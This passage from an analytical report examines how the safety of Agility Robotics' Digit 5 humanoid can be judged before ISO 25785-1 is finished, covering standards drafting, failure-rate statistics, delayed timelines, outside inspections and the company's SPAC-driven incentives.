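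Agility answers that a consensus standard draws on views from across the industry, unlike "siloed-off corporate best practices". This argument has some merit, since competitors have good reason to resist a clause that favours Agility. The national votes also involve people who do not make humanoids. Ireland's robotics committee lists 27 organisations, including the robot makers ABB and KUKA, eight universities and the state's Health and Safety Authority.

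The Irish committee also shows how weak this check can be. It took part in 17 of 28 international votes in 2025. Its work programme includes ISO 25785-1, but it does not list the group drafting that standard among the ISO working groups it follows. No trade union is a member, although warehouse workers will bear much of the risk. Novanta describes drafting meetings that last several days, with smaller groups working in between. Companies that can pay engineers to attend will find it easier to influence the text.

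Consensus drafting and national votes probably stop one company from writing the standard to suit itself. They offer less protection against an interest all manufacturers share, such as getting their robots out of cells quickly. The European review for listing is a useful extra check because it comes after the drafting and many standards fail it. Shelton also told the senators that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data". Outsiders could judge that argument much more easily if the standard included numerical limits and tests that a robot can fail.

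### Assessing a robot before the standard is ready

Manufacturers are not waiting for the standard to be published. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected in October 2026 that humanoids would leave their cages within 18 months, while the rules were "nowhere near ready". Wise said in 2025 that ISO's timeline did not constrain Agility's work on getting Digit out of its cell.

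Fraunhofer IPA says manufacturers can use other standards in the meantime, but must show clearly which requirements they have adopted. The natural starting point is ISO 12100, the Type A standard on risk assessment, which already applies to humanoids. Manufacturers identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious it is, reduce the risk and document what remains. They can take reliability grades from ISO 13849-1 and contact force limits from ISO 10218, but have to supply much of the reasoning about falls themselves.

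Fraunhofer IPA's own tests show how a borrowed limit can help. Its researchers measured collision forces from a walking Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid that weighs 35 kg. At about one metre per second, the robot's abdomen struck with roughly 530 newtons, while ISO 10218 puts the pain threshold for a person's abdomen at 220 newtons. Digit 5 weighs 3.7 times as much as the G1, so Agility would struggle to argue that Digit could walk into someone without hurting them.

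An independent laboratory can then check the manufacturer's evidence, as one did when it inspected Digit in its cell. The customer also has to assess the workplace, because the laboratory's evaluation of the robot does not cover every aisle where it might walk. Koetsier warns against relying on polished demonstrations, which show what a robot can do in ideal conditions but not how it behaves in the rare situations that determine whether it is safe.

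The main difficulty is deciding how much risk is acceptable. Agility describes safety as a "statistical calculation of risk of human injury, validated by 3rd parties", but a third party can check the calculation without agreeing that the risk is low enough. One assessor might accept one fall near a person per million hours, and another might demand a rate ten times lower. Agility expects an international standard to let insurers know whether a new robot complies. Until that standard exists, a company buying Digit 5 needs to see the rates Agility assumed for falls and for failures to detect a person, along with the evidence for both.

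## Johnson's timetable and the evidence so far

Agility plans to deliver the first Digit 5 robots to selected "early access" customers in the first half of 2027 and to make the robot generally available by the end of that year, according to secwatch.observer's *Agility Robotics-Churchill XI SPAC set to close Nov 4* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing. Johnson and her colleagues had previously given more optimistic dates.

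### How the dates moved

At the Barcelona trade show in March 2025, Johnson said Agility planned to demonstrate cooperative safety by the end of the year, according to Mobile World Live's *Agility Robotics bets on Digit to transform workforce*. ITPro reported a bolder forecast from the same show, that people and humanoids would be able to work truly side by side within the year. By November, Johnson was describing "the first prototype together in our labs" and aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*.

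Her most confident statement comes from an undated McKinsey transcript. She said that cooperative safety was a hard problem, "but we have solved it", and that Agility would introduce its next robot "at the end of next year". Late 2025 seems the most likely date for the statement, because "the end of next year" would then fall just before the early-2027 sales date she gave in November 2025. If she was speaking in late 2024, she called the problem solved about a year before she described a first prototype.

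Agility Robotics said in an unsigned March 2026 release that it was "on track to deliver the first cooperatively safe humanoid in 2026". Around August, eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* reported that the first units would reach customers in December 2026.

| Stage | Earlier date | Outcome or current plan |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | End of 2025 (Johnson, March 2025) | Public showing in September 2026 |
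| Unveiling | "End of next year" (Johnson, probably late 2025) | September 2026 |
| First deliveries | December 2026 (eWeek, about August 2026) | First half of 2027 |
| General sale | Early 2027 (Johnson, November 2025) | End of 2027 |

The demonstration came about nine months late, unless Agility held an earlier one privately. First deliveries have slipped by up to six months and general sale by most of a year. Early access in early 2027 does not meet Johnson's November forecast, which was for full availability. The March 2026 promise holds only if "deliver" meant "unveil".

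Only the unveiling happened on schedule, assuming the McKinsey interview took place in late 2025. It was still later than Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, had previously expected. Its estimate was that Digit 5 would arrive by the end of 2025.

Delays of this size are common for new hardware, and a company that finds a safety problem should delay. The claim "We have solved it" is more questionable. A working prototype could show that Agility had found a design, but whether the design is safe enough depends on how often it fails.

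### What 65,000 hours can establish

The largest body of evidence is Digit's 65,000 hours of work at nine customer sites, roughly what nine robots would log in a year of 20-hour days. For the calculation only, we can assume that no safety function failed dangerously in that time.

If such failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). At 95% confidence, the highest rate consistent with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is λ ≈ 3/n. This result is known as the rule of three.

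Even with no failures in 65,000 hours, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 46 per million hours, while PL d allows at most one per million. Agility would need 3 million hours without a failure to bring the upper limit down to one per million. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

At the pace of Digit's first few years in industry, 3 million hours would take more than a century. Agility plans to deploy around 800 Digit 5s in 2027, according to Crowe's *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (2026), and 800 robots working 20 hours a day would reach that total in about six months. But people would be working beside those robots while the evidence was being collected. The fleet would have about six dangerous failures a year at the PL d ceiling, and about 270 at the highest rate consistent with the 65,000 hours.

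Most of these failures would not injure anyone, because a broken person detector does no harm while the aisle is empty. But a slip on a wet floor could injure someone without counting against the grade.

The hours also come from earlier generations of Digit, according to secwatch.observer's *SEC declares effective Churchill XI/Agility Robotics S-4* (2026). Those robots worked behind barriers, so the record contains almost no encounters with people of the kind that Digit 5 has to handle. The record is better evidence of how often Digit falls, though Digit 5 is heavier and has new legs. The number of falls per thousand hours would be more useful to a buyer than the total number of hours.

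Digit's success at its ordinary work doesn't show that it is safe near people. It had moved 100,000 bins at GXO's Georgia warehouse by November 2025 with about 98% accuracy, according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Agility's accounts. That implies around 2,000 errors, which a warehouse can tolerate if they are misplaced bins. But if a person detector was right 98% of the time and ten people passed it every hour, it would miss someone every five hours on average.

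### Calculating what nobody can wait to observe

Engineers can instead calculate a failure rate from the design. For example, a safety function might have two channels, either of which can stop the robot. Each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a self-test every 20 hours finds any failed channel. (These figures are illustrative and do not describe Digit.) Both channels would fail independently between the same two tests only about twice in a billion hours.

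Some faults can disable both channels together, such as overheating, a failure in a shared power supply or a bug in software that both use. If 2% of failures are of this kind, the whole function fails about twice in ten million hours, a hundred times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. It would still meet PL d, but nearly all the remaining risk would come from shared causes. Digit's battery is an obvious shared cause to examine.

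Fault testing checks these assumptions. Engineers unplug a sensor, corrupt a message or halt a processor, then see whether the robot still reaches a safe state. In an afternoon they can cause faults that might take decades to occur naturally. But they can only test faults that someone has thought of. The method also suits faults in wiring and processors better than errors by a neural network, such as failing to detect a crouching worker.

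The launch demonstrations show that Digit 5 can step aside, stop or sit down when a person approaches, but they are weak evidence of how reliably it does so. By the rule of three, even 30 flawless encounters would show only that the robot fails less than about one time in ten.

### Outside inspections

Agility's main outside evidence is the field inspection by an OSHA-recognised laboratory, which the company announced on 24 November 2025, according to Agility Robotics' *The Latest From Agility*. The laboratory examined Digit on a customer's commercial production line. Such audits check on site for mechanical, electric shock and interaction hazards. Agility says that passing allowed it to move Digit from work at "putwalls", the racks where staff sort orders, to recycling empty bins.

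*Beyond the Hype*, Agility Robotics' statement on the inspection, acknowledges that these evaluations are "site-specific" but doesn't mention that Digit was in a work cell. It still calls Digit a "regulatory-approved asset", which goes too far because OSHA recognises the laboratory but does not approve robots, and the laboratory passed one installation of an earlier model.

Digit 5 appears to have no public third-party certificate for working near people as of early December 2026. Some of its components are further along. In June, NVIDIA said that the German testing company TÜV Rheinland was inspecting the IGX Thor computer and Halos software for "functional safety certification readiness", a step short of certification.

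Agility also plans to join NVIDIA's inspection programme for makers of robots and vehicles, according to humanoid.guide's *NVIDIA Halos safety platform adds Agility Digit as first adopter*. A US accreditation body has accredited the programme's laboratory, and several certification companies recognise its work. This gives the programme some credibility, although NVIDIA has an interest in products built on its chips passing. The article also questions how much of a process developed for self-driving cars will apply to legged robots working among forklifts and pallets.

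A certificate for the computer would be useful because it would show that the hardware and basic software detect their own faults. It wouldn't show that Agility's detector recognises a person half hidden by a pallet, or that the 129 kg robot can sit down in time. Showing that would require assessing the complete robot, and ISO 25785-1, the standard meant for such machines, is still a committee draft.

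### What Agility stands to gain and lose

Agility went public by merging with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), which is a listed shell company that raises money to buy a private business. The deal valued Agility at $2.5 billion and closed on 4 November 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Agility Robotics closes SPAC merger at $2.5B equity value* (2026). Rojas reports that the shares opened the next day at $11.26, above the $10 deal price.

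Agility raised a total of $465 million. In June it had expected roughly $620 million, according to Turoczy (2026) in *Agility SPAC merger approved, with Nasdaq trading expected November 5, 2026*. Shareholders in a SPAC can take their money back before a merger, and holders of more than 60% of Churchill's public shares did, withdrawing about $262 million. The withdrawals are only weak evidence of doubt about Digit, because shareholders who withdrew were guaranteed $10.29 a share before anyone knew the opening price. Agility used about $100 million in cash in 2025. At that rate the new money would last less than five years, and building hundreds of robots will increase spending.

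The company's existing business is very small. According to 钛媒体, about 63.5% of its $1.8 million in 2025 revenue came from related parties, meaning customers with ties to the company. Other customers paid about $650,000 that year, and the operating loss was $140 million.

The growth is supposed to come from Digit 5. Crowe reports more than $300 million in multi-year orders for it, all from one customer. Agility expects to earn about $535,000 from each rented robot over five years, or $400,000 from each one it sells, so the orders would cover roughly 560 to 750 robots. The customer's commitment depends on contractual milestones, features and technical specifications, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026), which draws on reporting by Ars Technica.

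The plan for 800 robots in 2027 is hard to reconcile with the release dates. If general sale starts only at the end of that year, most of the 800 would have to go to early-access customers. Early access is when Agility should learn how Digit 5 behaves around people, and expanding that fast would leave little time to fix any problems it finds.

These finances create an incentive to give optimistic dates. Agility's valuation is about 1,400 times its 2025 revenue, so investors are paying almost entirely for robots it has yet to deliver. Part of the company's pitch to them was that its robots would work near people. *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that when the company announced the merger in June, Hurst said upcoming versions of Digit would work alongside humans. Existing shareholders generally cannot sell until early May 2027, in the middle of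 the early-access period, so bad news about the schedule that spring would cost them money. They can sell sooner if the share price rises enough.

If a Digit 5 fell on someone and injured them during early access, Agility could also lose its one $300 million customer and much of its reputation. There is some evidence that Agility will accept an inconvenient delay, since it moved its planned first deliveries from December to 2027 shortly before Churchill's shareholders voted on the merger.

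A missed deadline costs money immediately, while an injury may never happen, so a company short of revenue will be tempted to release too early. The conditions on the orders could counteract this temptation if they require Digit 5 to pass demanding safety tests, but would make it worse if they mainly reward delivery dates and lifting capacity.

### Why industry comes before homes

Johnson is more cautious about homes. Agility wants to take Digit there eventually, but she told McKinsey that it would take time to introduce robots more widely, and "certainly time before they are in our homes". "Everyone is obsessed with seeing these robots in the home," Diez told Bloomberg at the launch of Digit 5, adding that the way there "is through industry". Claims Journal carried the article.

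In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics argues that it is safer to deploy robots in industry before homes because the company can make assumptions about people and spaces in industry and then validate them. A warehouse employs adults, who can learn how the robot behaves, and its managers can keep the floor clear and mark out walking routes. At home, a toddler might crawl up behind the robot or a dog might run between its legs, and no safety engineer will have assessed the space.

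Many rooms would also be too small. In the earlier illustrative example, a robot needed 5.7 metres to stop and sit before a walking person reached it. With less space than that, Digit would spend much of the day sitting.

Diez said home robots need cooperative safety, but many useful jobs in the home would require more. Johnson mentioned elder care to McKinsey, and a robot that helps someone out of a chair has to touch them. Even collaborative safety only covers a person and a robot sharing an object. Starting in industry is sensible, and experience with falls and worn parts will carry over to later robots. But most of the assumptions about people and spaces that Agility validates in warehouses won't hold in a home.
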